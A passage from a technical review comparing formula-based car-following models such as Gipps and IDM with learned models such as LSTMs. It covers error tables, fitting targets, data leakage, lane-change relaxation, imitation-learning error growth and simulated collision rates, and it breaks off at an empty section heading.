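In the most complete test of this choice, Shahid and Fleming compared four formulas with three learned models on the AstaZero, Hefei and Naples platoons. The formulas were Gipps, the IDM and two versions of the full velocity difference model, in which the follower moves toward a speed that suits its gap and also responds to the difference between its speed and the leader's. The learned models were an LSTM, a Gaussian process and kernel ridge regression. The last two compare the present situation with recorded ones and combine the recorded outcomes,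 rather than using a fixed set of weights as a network does. A function called a kernel determines which situations count as similar.

The researchers fitted every model three times on each dataset, once each to acceleration, speed and the gap. They tested the models in closed loop on the last 20% of each recording. The LSTM received the last five readings, while the two kernel methods received only the latest one. The table shows the errors of the Gipps model and the LSTM.

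| Dataset | Fitted to | Gipps, speed RMSE (m/s) | LSTM, speed RMSE (m/s) | Gipps, gap RMSE (m) | LSTM, gap RMSE (m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AstaZero | acceleration | 5.08 | 104.73 | 418.31 | 47,918.08 |
| AstaZero | speed | 0.38 | 0.22 | 8.92 | 85.88 |
| AstaZero | gap | 0.39 | 0.079 | 2.24 | 0.16 |
| Hefei | acceleration | 1.34 | 3.81 | 122.23 | 770.2 |
| Hefei | speed | 0.46 | 0.12 | 6.81 | 3.88 |
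| Hefei | gap | 0.45 | 0.10 | 2.81 | 0.25 |
| Naples | acceleration | 3.31 | 20.47 | 61.18 | 1,654.78 |
| Naples | speed | 0.618 | 0.39 | 1.77 | 20.88 |
| Naples | gap | 0.68 | 0.16 | 2.44 | 0.12 |

When both models are fitted to the gap, the LSTM's gap error is 11 to 20 times smaller than the Gipps model's. When both are fitted to speed, the LSTM has the lower speed error on all three datasets, but on two of them its gap error is about ten times the Gipps model's. A paper that reported only speed errors would not show this larger gap error. When the LSTM is fitted to acceleration, its acceleration RMSE on AstaZero is only 0.31 m/s², but its gap error is 48 km on a circuit 5.7 km long.

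Fitting to acceleration also increases the Gipps model's error, but much less than an LSTM's. The Gipps formula slows the follower whenever the gap is too short for the speed, which corrects part of each error. An LSTM isn't guaranteed to learn such a correction.

The next table gives each model's lowest gap error, whichever quantity it was fitted to.

| Model | AstaZero (m) | Hefei (m) | Naples (m) |
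|---|---|---|---|
| Gipps | 2.24 | 2.81 | 1.77 |
| IDM | 2.52 | 2.12 | 1.28 |
| Velocity difference, linear version | 4.96 | 3.66 | 1.70 |
| Velocity difference, curved version | 4.59 | 5.05 | 1.92 |
| Gaussian process | 1.19 | 1.56 | 2.54 |
| Kernel ridge regression | 2.36 | 2.50 | 1.66 |
| LSTM | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.12 |

Apart from the LSTM, the learned models have no consistent advantage. The Gaussian process beats both Gipps and the IDM on two datasets and loses to both on the third, and kernel ridge regression is about level with Gipps. (Picking the best of three results on the test data flatters every model a little.)

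The LSTM's gap RMSE of 0.25 m is hard to explain unless the measurements were much better than their stated accuracy and the driver was unusually regular. The recorded Hefei gaps could be wrong by up to 2 m, and a simulation driven only by the leader's motion can't reproduce errors in measuring the follower or the unprompted changes in gap that the Hefei drivers showed. Shahid and Fleming describe the test as closed-loop, but errors this small would be expected if some recorded information about the follower had remained among the inputs. For instance, a network given the follower's recorded speed could track the gap by adding up speed differences. The LSTM's lead over Gipps may be real, but its size needs confirmation.

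### Why the best target differs between models

Shahid and Fleming found that the choice of target affected the errors more than the choice of model or dataset did. The best target depended on the model but not on the dataset. For the formulas and the LSTM they recommend the gap or speed, and for the two kernel methods acceleration or speed. (In their appendix, speed gives the Gaussian process its lowest gap error on all three datasets, although their text names acceleration as its best target.)

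The researchers say the argument about gap and speed applies to the formulas and the LSTM because both minimize squared errors by adjusting a fixed set of parameters. The Gaussian process instead maximizes the probability of the recorded data. Kernel ridge regression does minimize squared errors, but it searches among whole functions, which they think explains why it behaves differently.

The first reason is only partly convincing for the LSTM, because "target" means something different for a learned model. A formula always outputs an acceleration, and the target determines which error in the simulated drive the search minimizes. For a learned model, the target is also the output. An LSTM fitted to the gap predicts the next gap directly, so its errors do not accumulate through two integrations, from acceleration to speed and from speed to gap. This alone could explain much of its success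 with that target.

When a model predicts the gap directly, small errors in successive gaps imply large errors in speed and acceleration, just as small errors in recorded positions do. This probably explains the trouble with the kernel methods. Kernel ridge regression fitted to the gap had an acceleration RMSE of 162 m/s² on the Hefei data, which suggests that its predicted gaps fluctuated from one time step to the next.

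### One driver or all drivers

Researchers can fit a formula separately to each driver or once for all drivers. When Xu and colleagues fitted the Gipps model to each Waymo trajectory separately, its closed-loop gap error was 0.67 m. With one set of parameters for all 1,564 trajectories, the error was 5.17 m. The IDM's error rose from 0.69 to 5.57 m. The fitting method therefore changed each formula's error by more than 4 m, while the two formulas differed by 2 cm when fitted separately and 40 cm when fitted once for all trajectories.

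With shared parameters, Gipps had the lowest gap and speed errors of all twelve formulas on the Waymo data. Its speed error was 0.85 m/s, slightly below the 0.90 m/s of Adewale's MLP on about 1,500 Waymo pairs. Xu and colleagues scored the formula on the same trajectories they fitted it to, but a handful of parameters can't encode 1,564 trajectories. They also ran it in closed loop, which is harder than predicting one second ahead. A calibrated Gipps model may well match a plain MLP on this data, although the LSTM's error of 0.585 m/s is clearly lower. The Gipps error was much higher in the six-pair comparison, averaging 1.03 m/s, which suggests that those pairs were unusually difficult or that the formula was poorly calibrated.

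It also matters whether a model was fitted to data from the test driver. Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during fitting. It is most severe when researchers split individual readings at random, as in the Stuttgart experiment. Shahid and Fleming avoided a random split by fitting their models to the first 80% of each recording and testing them on the end. Both parts came from the same driver, so the result shows how well the models predict the later behaviour of a driver whose earlier data they were fitted to.

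Abassi and colleagues used a stricter split, in which no vehicle appears in both the training and test sets. Even then, a test driver on a freeway may be in the same jam as drivers from the training set, or directly behind one of them. The team also fitted models on one freeway and tested them on another, which removes this overlap.

### Smoothing and effort

Some smoothing of camera data is unavoidable. Abassi and colleagues report that position errors of about 10 cm in the NGSIM recordings produce false accelerations of up to 20 m/s². In *Microscopic Calibration and Validation of Car-Following Models*, Treiber and Kesting (2014) therefore studied how smoothing, sampling rate and measurement error each affect calibration.

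Changing the smoothing method can make the same model look better on one measure and worse on another. With a rolling mean, one equation in *NOVA* explained 29% of the variance in acceleration and had an RMSE of 1.87 m/s². With another common filter and a slightly different forecasting window, it explained only 12%, but its RMSE fell to 1.43 m/s². Both numbers were higher with the rolling mean because it left more variation in the data.

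Smoothing can also put future data into the inputs. A centred mean of 15 readings includes the seven that follow the current moment. Abassi and colleagues moved the target 0.8 s ahead, but they smoothed it over 15 readings too, so the inputs and the target still share seven readings that a car on the road would not yet have.

The last source of unfairness is unequal effort, since researchers usually try several designs of the new model and fit the old one once. Shahid and Fleming tried different numbers of layers, units and past readings for their LSTM, and several kernels for the kernel methods, but fitted each formula with a standard genetic algorithm.

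A new model can look impressive because the IDM it is compared with was poorly fitted. In *NOVA*, the IDM explained −68% of the variance in acceleration, where always predicting the average would score zero. *NOVA* concludes that the formula's structure does not suit the data, but the IDM had to predict a smoothed acceleration 0.8 s later, which it was not designed to do, and three of its five parameters ended up at the limits of the permitted range. In the closed-loop test, its speed error after 30 s was 9.2 m/s, more than the median speed in the data (7.7 m/s). Xu and colleagues fitted the IDM to simulated drives on one of the same two freeways and got a speed error of 1.1 m/s with a single set of parameters. Their test was easier because they averaged over whole trajectories, including the easy first seconds, and scored the formula on the data used for fitting, but this is unlikely to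 explain an eightfold difference.

### The error that remains

Traffic researchers have long known that even a good fit leaves errors. In the early 2000s, Brockfeld, Kühne and Wagner, among others, compared formulas on shared recordings. A few years later, Kesting and Treiber fitted the IDM and a velocity difference model separately to each of three drivers in Stuttgart, using recordings of 250 to 400 s. The gap errors were still between 11% and 29%, which they describe as typical of earlier studies.

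The choice of error measure accounts for some of that range. A relative measure emphasizes slow traffic, where gaps are short, and an absolute one emphasizes fast traffic. For the third driver, the IDM's error was 18% by the relative measure and 11% by the absolute one. With a measure that combines the two, the IDM and the velocity difference model had errors of 13% and 19% for the third driver, but 26% and 27% for the second. Since the two models use different formulas and did about equally badly on the second driver, the driver is at least a plausible reason for the larger errors.

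Kesting and Treiber attribute much of the remaining error to drivers changing their own behaviour over time, rather than to differences between drivers. Adding a reaction time hardly helped, which they take as a sign that drivers compensate for their delay by anticipating. The Waymo results of Xu and colleagues, in which separate parameters removed almost 90% of the Gipps model's gap error, seem to conflict with this only because each Waymo scene lasts just 20 seconds. Parameters fitted to so short a drive capture how the driver was behaving at that moment as well as their habits. Over five minutes, the error is larger because one set of parameters has to cover several changes in behaviour.

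No model can predict a change in a driver's mood before it begins, though an LSTM may detect one sooner than a formula with fixed parameters. The error from such unpredictable behavior also shrinks the measured difference between good models. If it contributes 0.3 m/s to the speed RMSE, and two models add independent errors of 0.4 and 0.2 m/s, their total errors are √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.50 m/s and √(0.09 + 0.04) = 0.36 m/s. The second model has half the avoidable error of the first, but its measured error is only 28% lower.

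Averaging over many drivers can also hide differences between models. *How do human factors affect the explanatory power of driver models?* (Punzo, Iannelli and colleagues, 2026) shows five models whose error distributions look almost the same on three datasets, although comparing them trajectory by trajectory gives a clear ranking. If model A has errors of 1, 1 and 4 m on three drives and model B has 2 m on each, both average 2 m, but A is better on two of the three drives. Punzo and colleagues therefore score each model by the share of trajectories on which it is the best, minus the share on which it is the worst. A second score accounts for the size of the differences. Both scores depend on which models are compared, so they can't replace an error in metres.

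### What a fair test would look like

A fair comparison of the Gipps model and an LSTM would use drivers that neither model has seen, preferably on a different road. Both models would get the first 30 seconds of each driver's recording. The researchers would use these seconds to adjust the Gipps parameters to that driver, starting from values fitted to the training drivers, and the LSTM would receive them as its history. Both models would then follow the recorded leader in closed loop for at least another 30 seconds. Waymo's 20-second scenes are too short for this, so a test with self-driving cars needs longer recordings.

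In a fair test, both models would have the same information about the leader, and smoothing would use only past readings. Researchers would fit both models to the gap, try a similar number of settings for each, choose the settings using data from a separate group of drivers, and use the test drivers only once. They would also train the LSTM several times, because a single run may do well by chance.

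The results should include each model's speed and gap errors after 1, 10 and 30 seconds, alongside those of persistence and the IDM. They should also include the number of collisions and the number of drivers for whom each model was better. With 100 test drivers, a model that is no better than its rival would have less than a 2% chance of doing better for 61 or more of them. Of the published comparisons with the Gipps model, the one in Chennai comes closest to this standard, but it tests predictions only half a second ahead.

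## In which situations are prediction errors largest, and why?

Most published errors are averages, and a small share of drives can account for much of an average. Zhou and colleagues show this for 185 vehicle pairs in a freeway lane they kept out of training. Their prediction loss appears to be the sum of the mean squared errors in acceleration, speed and spacing. Spacing contributes nearly all of it, so the square root of the loss is roughly the spacing error in metres.

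| Model | Median loss | Loss at the 95th percentile | Rough gap error, median | Rough gap error, 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 12.71 | 96.29 | 3.6 m | 9.8 m |
| Gated recurrent unit | 15.56 | 178.61 | 3.9 m | 13.4 m |
| Simple recurrent network | 15.89 | 197.04 | 4.0 m | 14.0 m |
| IDM | 24.52 | 218.32 | 5.0 m | 14.8 m |

The LSTM's predicted gap was off by less than 4 m on a typical drive, but by about 10 m or more on the worst 5% of drives. The three recurrent networks have similar median errors, so the losses of 179 and 197 for the two weaker ones are due to their worst drives rather than their usual performance.

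The IDM has the highest loss in both columns. Zhou and colleagues link its worst cases to emergency lane changes and aggressive following, although the distribution alone isn't enough to confirm that. The IDM presumably also used a single set of parameters for every driver in the test lane, which makes large errors likely for unusual drivers.

### Hard braking

Networks tend to predict braking that is too gentle, as both networks did in Rome. Some formulas probably brake too hard. In the simulated emergencies of *SEIDM* (2026), which proposes a safer version of the IDM, the Krauss model braked at up to 7.0 m/s². This hard braking, like that of the IDM and the Gipps model after a cut-in, is a property of the formula, not a measured difference from real drivers.

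Networks probably underestimate hard braking because they see so little of it. Laughter (2026), in *Kinematic Discriminants of Deceleration Behavior Modes in Car-Following*, searched 1.06 million NGSIM readings, or about 29 hours of following, for episodes in which a car slowed by more than 0.5 m/s² for at least a second. There were 492, and only about 24 of them exceeded 3 m/s². (Laughter calls all 492 "hard braking", but 0.5 m/s² is roughly what a car loses when its driver lifts off the accelerator.)

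Only 17 episodes lasted two seconds, which seems too few for traffic that includes jams and city streets. The true number is probably higher, because noise in the NGSIM accelerations can push a single reading back across the threshold and split a long episode into pieces too short to count. But even ten times as many episodes above 3 m/s², each lasting two seconds, would make up only about 0.5% of the readings.

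Events this rare have little influence on an average loss. Suppose that one reading in a thousand involves hard braking. Network A misses the follower's acceleration by 0.2 m/s² in ordinary driving and by 3 m/s² in hard braking. Network B misses it by 0.22 m/s² and 1.5 m/s². Their mean square errors are

A: 0.999 × 0.04 + 0.001 × 9 = 0.049

B: 0.999 × 0.0484 + 0.001 × 2.25 = 0.051.

Training therefore favors network A, although B is twice as accurate when a collision is most likely. A designer can give rare moments more weight in the loss, but this usually somewhat reduces accuracy in ordinary driving.

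Calibrated formulas have the same problem, since their parameters also come mostly from ordinary driving. But a formula like Gipps's has a stopping rule that makes the follower brake in an emergency, even if the recordings contain no emergencies. The braking may be too strong or too weak, because braking rates are hard to estimate from calm driving.

Some learned models cannot reproduce emergency braking, however long they are trained. *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) criticizes earlier reinforcement learning models for limiting acceleration to a range too narrow to include full braking.

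### Stop-and-go traffic

The best evidence on the Gipps model's errors in slow traffic comes from *Evaluating Parametric Car-Following Models in Naturalistic Congestion* (Hou, Kusari and Lin, 2024). The study used recordings of ordinary drivers near Ann Arbor, Michigan, whose cars carried a forward radar, pedal sensors and video cameras. Hou, Kusari and Lin extracted 56 stretches of following in highway congestion, about 1.9 hours in all, and simulated the Gipps model, the IDM and three other models in closed loop behind the recorded leaders.

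With parameters that earlier researchers had fitted to faster traffic, the Gipps model had the largest errors of the five formulas. The main reason was a standstill margin of 7.83 m, far longer than people leave in a jam. That figure may include the length of a car, as Gipps's own parameter does, in which case the simulated follower left an extra car length of space. Calibration on the congestion data reduced the margin to 1.77 m, and all five formulas then performed about equally well.

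They also failed in the same places. Hou and colleagues watched the videos of the stretches where all the formulas disagreed with the driver, and found several habits that none of them can represent:

- **Coasting.** Drivers often take their foot off the accelerator and let the car roll without braking. The speed falls slowly and the gap may grow for many seconds, while a formula keeps adjusting its speed to the leader's.
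- **Idle creep.** A car with an automatic gearbox moves forward by itself when the driver releases the brake. One driver repeatedly used this to creep along the queue without touching the accelerator. A 2007 Honda Accord reached 1.39 m/s this way.
- **Changing standards.** One driver stopped 3.5 m behind the leader early in a jam and just over 0.5 m behind it later. A formula with a fixed margin of 1.77 m is about 1.7 m too close in the first case and 1.3 m too far back in the second.
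- **Distraction.** Some of the large errors coincided with a driver using a phone, for example.

A neural network could in principle learn the first two habits, because both leave a recognizable pattern in the speed profile. Hou and colleagues tested no neural networks, so it is unknown whether one would learn these habits from this data.

Errors in slow traffic can be small in metres but large relative to the gap. In one low-speed example from Zhou and colleagues, the plain LSTM's mean square spacing error was 1.52 m² (a root mean square error of about 1.2 m), far below its average for the whole test lane. But gaps in a jam are also short. If the real gap is 0.5 m and the model predicts 1.77 m, the error is only 1.3 m but about 250% of the gap. Hou and colleagues calibrated their formulas to relative errors, which gives short gaps a lot of weight and may be one reason the five formulas ended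 up so similar.

### Starting from rest

None of these studies reports a separate error for the moment when a queue starts to move, but the error from mistiming the start is easy to calculate. Suppose a model predicts that the follower sets off immediately and accelerates at 1.5 m/s² to 12 m/s, and the real driver does the same one second later. The predicted speed is 1.5 m/s too high for most of the acceleration and then becomes correct, but the predicted position stays 12 m too far forward.

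The usual inputs don't show whether a stopped driver will be slow to start. Before the leader moves, both speeds are zero and the gap is constant, whether the driver behind is watching the road or reading a message. The Gipps model gives attentive and distracted drivers the same reaction time. An LSTM could recognize a slow starter from earlier starts in the same jam, but only if its memory covers them. Zhou and colleagues gave their networks only one second of history.

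### Long gaps

When the leader is far ahead, its speed is little help in predicting what the follower will do next. Some drivers catch up, others stay back, and the same driver may do either. The Gipps model assumes that a driver with enough room accelerates toward the desired speed. For example, suppose a follower is driving at 15 m/s, 100 m behind a leader at the same speed, and has a desired speed of 20 m/s and a maximum acceleration of 1.7 m/s². With a one-second time step, the formula predicts 15.9 m/s after one second and 18.3 m/s after five. If the driver stays at 15 m/s, the prediction is too high at every step.

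A network trained on many such drivers will predict something between catching up and staying back, so it should make smaller errors in both directions. *When Context Is Not Enough* presents a network that also estimates how uncertain its prediction is. In one example, a driver brakes behind another car and then accelerates into open road. The network's uncertainty rises as the road clears, which the researchers attribute to the driver having more options, such as following closely or accelerating assertively. In another example, a driver constantly speeds up and slows down in close traffic, but the uncertainty stays low because the car ahead leaves the driver few options.

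Uncertain moments are not always dangerous. An error of 0.5 m/s could be serious in dense traffic, even though a 2 m/s error may hardly matter on an open road.

### Lane changes and cut-ins

A lane change gives the follower a new leader, so the gap can halve within one time step. Keane and Gao (2020), in *A formulation of the relaxation phenomenon for lane changing dynamics*, measured the effect using about 2,000 vehicles from the repaired NGSIM data. Of these, 1,101 changed lanes or had a leader that did. They tested the IDM, an optimal velocity model, an LSTM and the Newell model, in which the follower copies the leader's path with a fixed delay and distance. Position errors below are mean square errors in m². The last two columns give the share of vehicles whose simulated acceleration always stayed within plausible limits, normally −6 to 4 m/s².

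| Model | Position error, no lane change | Position error, lane change | Plausible acceleration, no lane change | Plausible acceleration, lane change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDM | 1.87 | 4.41 | 94% | 57% |
| Optimal velocity | 2.90 | 7.98 | 74% | 39% |
| Newell | 5.73 | 16.03 | 84% | 7% |
| LSTM | 32.4 | 77.5 | 100% | 99% |

Lane changes multiplied the error by 2.4 to 2.8 for every model, learned or not. The LSTM's errors were much higher than the formulas', but Keane and Gao fitted the formulas to each vehicle separately and trained one LSTM for all of them, so the difference isn't evidence that the LSTM is a worse model.

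The last column shows that after a lane change, the formulas often predict harder braking or acceleration than any real driver would use. The LSTM predicts the wrong position, but its predicted acceleration remains plausible.

The formulas overreact because they treat a short gap as an emergency. Real drivers accept an unusually short gap when they change lanes and then lengthen it gradually, which traffic researchers call relaxation. Keane and Gao reproduce this by changing what the model receives as its gap:

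gap given to the model = real gap + r × (old gap − new gap at the lane change),

where r falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a relaxation time of, for example, 15 s. (They adjust the leader's speed in the same way.) If a gap of 30 m suddenly becomes 13 m, the model still receives 30 m at first. If the real gap is still 13 m halfway through, the model receives 21.5 m. In Keane and Gao's calculation for the Newell model, a follower at 20 m/s that loses 17 m of its gap immediately slows by 11.3 m/s without relaxation. With relaxation over 15 s, it slows by only about 1.1 m/s for most of that time.

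Relaxation reduced the lane-change error to 3.33 for the IDM, 8.47 for the Newell model and 52.0 for the LSTM. An extra input showing when a lane change had happened may also have contributed to the LSTM's improvement. This version's error on vehicles without lane changes rose from 32.4 to 39.0. Even with relaxation, lane-changing vehicles remained harder to predict than the rest, and a few that changed lanes several times contributed much of the error.

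Keane and Gao did not test the Gipps model, but it probably overreacts in the same way, because it also has no relaxation and brakes at 6.3 m/s² in the worked cut-in, where the gap drops to 5 m. Hou and colleagues did test it, and they describe one driver who changed lanes into a short gap and kept going. All five formulas, including Gipps's, slowed down to restore a safe distance. When the leader then braked, the real driver had to brake hard, while the formulas slowed much more smoothly, which was arguably better driving but a wrong prediction of this driver.

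### Traffic signals and other missing causes

Two drivers in the same position at a traffic signal may react differently. Suppose followers approach at 14 m/s as the light turns yellow, and half brake at 3 m/s² while the other half hold their speed. A network trained on squared error predicts an acceleration of −1.5 m/s², because this gives an average squared error of 2.25, compared with 4.5 for predicting either real reaction. After two seconds, the predicted speed is 11 m/s, but the real cars are travelling at 8 or 14 m/s.

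The error is larger if the network does not receive the state of the signal. Suppose the light is yellow in only one of twenty otherwise identical approaches, and drivers hold their speed in the other nineteen. The average acceleration is then −0.075 m/s², so the network predicts almost no braking. Classical formulas also lack this input, and Hou and colleagues limited their study to highway congestion partly because the formulas cannot account for signals and pedestrians.

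Even complete inputs might not determine how a driver reacts. The experiments in *Empirical basis for car-following theory development* suggest that drivers choose a new acceleration only at irregular intervals, and that each choice is partly random. A network can represent this randomness by assigning a probability to each possible reaction instead of predicting a single value.

A driver may also react to a vehicle other than the one directly ahead. Suppose three cars travel in a line at the same speed, and the driver at the back sees the front car's brake lights through the windows of the middle one. If this driver brakes at 2 m/s² one second before the middle car slows down, a model that receives only the middle car's motion does not predict the braking, and its predicted speed is 2 m/s too high by the end of that second. Similar errors occur when a driver makes room for a car that is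 about to merge. Hou and colleagues found that such anticipation caused large errors in 3 of their original 60 sequences, and they excluded those three from calibration.

In Laughter's data, the leader was braking at the start of only 41% of the follower's braking episodes. The leader's motion could still explain the other 59%, because the followers were closing in at 4.7 m/s on average and a driver who is catching up has to slow down even if the leader holds its speed. In the most urgent group of episodes, the leader was braking in 67%.

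Supplying the missing vehicles should help, but the measured benefit is small. Five LSTMs of identical design, trained on NGSIM freeway data with different inputs and 30 times each, had these average errors in predicting the next acceleration:

| Vehicles in the inputs, besides the follower | Mean square error (× 10⁻³) |
|---|---|
| The leader | 1.58 |
| The leader and the vehicle ahead of it | 1.54 |
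| The leader and the vehicles ahead in the adjacent lanes | 1.56 |
| The leader and the vehicle behind the follower | 1.61 |
| All of these | 1.73 |

The improvement from adding data on a second leader was not statistically significant, and the network given data on every surrounding vehicle did worst. When the networks controlled a simulated line of six cars for 24 s, their accuracy didn't differ significantly either, but the cars moved less smoothly under the two networks given data on adjacent vehicles ahead.

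Drivers may respond to the car two ahead even if including it barely improves a network's average prediction. The next acceleration reading is easy to predict from the last few, so data on another vehicle can add little to a one-step prediction. The brake light two cars ahead also matters only in the short time before the leader reacts, so an improvement there has little effect on an average over all moments, just as poor predictions of hard braking do. A better test would compare the networks only in the seconds after the car two ahead starts to brake.

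### Pairs that mix automated and human-driven cars

Adewale and colleagues attribute their MLP's large errors for Waymo cars following humans to complex interactions, but two simpler explanations are at least as plausible. First, these pairs make up only 13% of the data, so they have little influence on the average loss. Second, the network's inputs don't include whether the follower is a human or a computer. If the two behave differently at the same gap and speeds, a network without memory can only predict an average, which will be closer to human behavior because human followers are more common. Training a separate network for automated followers would test both explanations, although 196 short pairs is not much training data.

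### Errors that persist

Drivers differ from any model's prediction even when nothing unusual is happening, and these differences persist. *A Strictly Proper Scoring-Rule Theory for Calibrating Stochastic Car-Following Models* (2026) examines repeated runs by 11 drivers and finds that the difference between actual and predicted acceleration is correlated over time. A driver who brakes a little harder than predicted now will probably still be doing so a moment later.

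*When Context Is Not Enough* attributes such persistence to causes that trajectory data usually omit, including brake lights, weather, the shape of the road and the driver's state of mind. In its highD data, the correlation most often had a time scale of about 0.76 s. With the simplest kernel in the paper, the correlation then falls to 0.61 after 0.76 s and 0.14 after 1.5 s. Knowing the driver's latest deviation therefore improves a prediction for about a second.

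The researchers simulated 30 vehicle pairs for ten seconds at a time and added random variation to each model's acceleration. The variation was correlated over time in one version and independent at every step in the other.

| Model | Gap RMSE, correlated variation | Gap RMSE, independent variation |
|---|---|---|
| Network based on an LSTM | 1.38 m | 4.50 m |
| MLP with past readings | 1.58 m | 3.63 m |
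| IDM | 2.42 m | 3.09 m |

The IDM with correlated variation had a lower gap error than either network with independent variation, although the LSTM-based network still did better on scores for the whole range of predicted speeds and gaps. Treating a driver's deviations as lasting can therefore matter more than replacing a formula with a network. Even the best combination occasionally had a large gap error.

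### Does the Gipps model err differently?

A fixed rule such as the Gipps model should produce steady errors in one direction, while a network should usually be close and occasionally far off. RMSE can't distinguish these patterns, because a steady error of 1 m/s gives the same RMSE as three exact predictions and one miss of 2 m/s. The average signed error would distinguish them, but none of these studies reports it for the Gipps model and a network on the same drives, so the contrast is mostly inferred from how the models work.

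Part of this explanation has been observed. In Hou and colleagues' simulations, the Gipps model with highway parameters kept too long a gap throughout. After calibration, it still kept a nearly constant distance at standstill, while real drivers varied theirs. Keane and Gao's results also partly support the explanation. For lane-changing vehicles, the LSTM's mean error was 2.8 times its median, compared with 1.8 times for the IDM, so a few large errors had more effect on the LSTM's average. But the IDM had separate parameters for each vehicle, which removes many of the large errors that unusual drivers would otherwise cause.

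Formula-based models can also make large errors. The IDM had the highest 95th-percentile error in Zhou and colleagues' test, and in another study the formula-based models, rather than the learned ones, reacted violently after lane changes. These errors probably came from fixed parameters and no tolerance for a temporarily short gap. Neither study included the Gipps model, but it has both features.

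The consistent part of a formula's error is easy to trace. If a driver follows as though τ were 0.8 s and the model uses 1.0 s, with equal braking rates, the predicted steady gap is 3 m too long at 10 m/s and 6 m too long at 20 m/s. Correcting τ removes both errors, as long as the driver's habits stay the same. No single stopping distance would have fit the driver who stopped 3.5 m behind the leader and later 0.5 m behind it.

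## Why can an accurate learned model still drive badly?

When a model's output moves a vehicle, in a closed-loop simulation or on a road, each mistake changes the gap that the model receives as its next input. The new gap is usually a little less like those in the training data, so the next prediction is likely to be a little worse. Machine learning researchers use the term distribution shift for a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is used, and here the model's own mistakes cause that difference.

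### A follower that brakes slightly late

Suppose two cars drive at 20 m/s with a gap of 27 m. The leader brakes at 3 m/s² in three stages, first to 11 m/s, then to 5 m/s, then to a stop. The real driver behind copies each stage one second later. Each stage shortens the gap by the drop in speed times the delay, so the first shortens it by 9 m.

A network has learned to do the same, but 1.3 s after the leader. In the third column, this delay stays constant. In the last column, it grows to 1.8 s once the gap is shorter than any in the network's training data at that speed.

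| Leader's speed | Gap, real driver | Gap, network with a constant delay | Gap, network with a growing delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 to 11 m/s | 18 m | 15.3 m | 15.3 m |
| 11 to 5 m/s | 12 m | 7.5 m | 4.5 m |
| 5 m/s to a stop | 7 m | 1.0 m | collision |

By the third stage, the last follower can't avoid the collision even if it reacts as fast as the real driver, because a one-second delay now uses up 5 m and only 4.5 m are left.

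The problem would hardly show up in a one-step test. The network's prediction is wrong for 0.3 s at the start and end of each stage, so 18 readings are each off by 0.3 m/s. In a one-minute recording, that gives an RMSE of about 0.05 m/s.

(The example leaves out recovery. A real driver who ends up too close usually drops back before the next stage, and a good model does too.)

### How fast errors can grow

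A network trained on recorded drivers learns by imitation, which means it learns to copy an expert's actions. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the total penalty for such a model's mistakes can grow with the square of the time it has to act.

The argument is short. Suppose the model picks a different action from the expert's with probability ε at each step, measured in the situations that the expert encounters. Over T steps, the chance of at least one mistake is at most Tε. After the first mistake, the model may be in situations that it never saw in training, and in the worst case every remaining step goes wrong. If a bad step costs at most 1, that adds at most T. The expected extra cost is therefore at most

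Tε × T = T²ε.

With ε = 0.001 and ten steps per second, the limit is 10 bad steps in ten seconds of driving and 40 in twenty seconds. The limit quadruples because doubling the time doubles both the chance of a mistake and the time left for a mistake to affect the driving.

Quadratic growth is the worst case. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) notes that some problems reach it, but also gives two conditions under which the cost grows only in proportion to T. The model's error rate must be ε in the situations its own actions create, and a single mistake must have a limited total cost, for example because the expert could recover from it within a few steps. Car-following often meets the second condition, since a driver who is 2 m too close can ease off. The first is harder to meet because recordings of good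 drivers contain few examples of correcting a bad gap.

The theorem also counts each action as right or wrong, which suits a choice between a few options better than an acceleration, where no prediction is exactly right. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) studies continuous actions such as acceleration and finds problems in which the error of simple imitators grows exponentially with time, even when the expert is smooth and the controlled system is stable. The result doesn't show that car-following is one of these problems, but it rules out a general guarantee that low error on recorded driving leads to good driving.

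### Collisions in FollowNet

The FollowNet benchmark has the largest set of collision counts for ordinary networks. Chen and colleagues trained an MLP and an LSTM on 70% of the events in each dataset and simulated 15-second events from a held-out 15%. They also tested the IDM and a reinforcement learning model, which learns by trial and error in simulation. The table gives the square roots of their mean square gap errors. The DAS1 and DAS2 datasets come from a US government trial of cars that communicate by radio.

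| Recordings | IDM, gap error | MLP, gap error | LSTM, gap error | MLP, events with a collision | LSTM, events with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| highD | 5.2 m | 4.9 m | 4.8 m | 75 (4.0%) | 7 (0.4%) |
| DAS1 | 19.2 m | 7.5 m | 8.4 m | 291 (11.6%) | 274 (11.0%) |
| DAS2 | 11.8 m | 4.9 m | 4.7 m | 87 (2.4%) | 56 (1.5%) |
| Waymo | 6.3 m | 4.1 m | 3.7 m | 10 (4.6%) | 1 (0.5%) |
| NGSIM | 7.4 m | 5.4 m | 4.9 m | 1 (0.3%) | 5 (1.7%) |
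| Lyft | 10.2 m | 5.1 m | 5.1 m | 0 | 0 |

(The benchmark's own collision rates are ten times higher. Its column is headed "%", but the counts show that the figures are per thousand.)

The networks had lower gap errors than the IDM on all six sets of recordings, but they hit the leader hundreds of times, while the IDM never did. On DAS1, the MLP crashed about once every two minutes of simulated driving. These networks were trained to minimize the gap error, so training them on the wrong quantity doesn't explain the crashes.

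The DAS1 recordings account for 70% of the collisions. Without them, the MLP crashed in 1.8% of events and the LSTM in 0.7%. The IDM's error is also by far the largest on DAS1, so these recordings are probably unusual in some way. But even 0.7% is far too high for a vehicle, since it means roughly one crash per 35 minutes of following.

The IDM probably avoided collisions on DAS1 by staying much too far back. Its gap error was 19 m, where the average gap is around 25 m, and it would have hit something if the errors had often been on the short side. *Counterfactual Closing-Acceleration Risk* (2026) describes the same effect in a simulation of leaders that brake suddenly. A pilot run with the IDM's default parameters produced no contact because the follower kept very large gaps, and the researchers had to add aggressive drivers to get realistic short gaps. A formula that never crashes can therefore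 be a poor guide to how often real drivers come close to crashing.

Some formulas also produce collisions. When Hou and colleagues simulated 60 stretches of congested driving, the Gipps model, the IDM and an ACC formula produced no collisions, but two formulas without a firm minimum distance produced collisions in two of the stretches.

### Outputs that no car could follow

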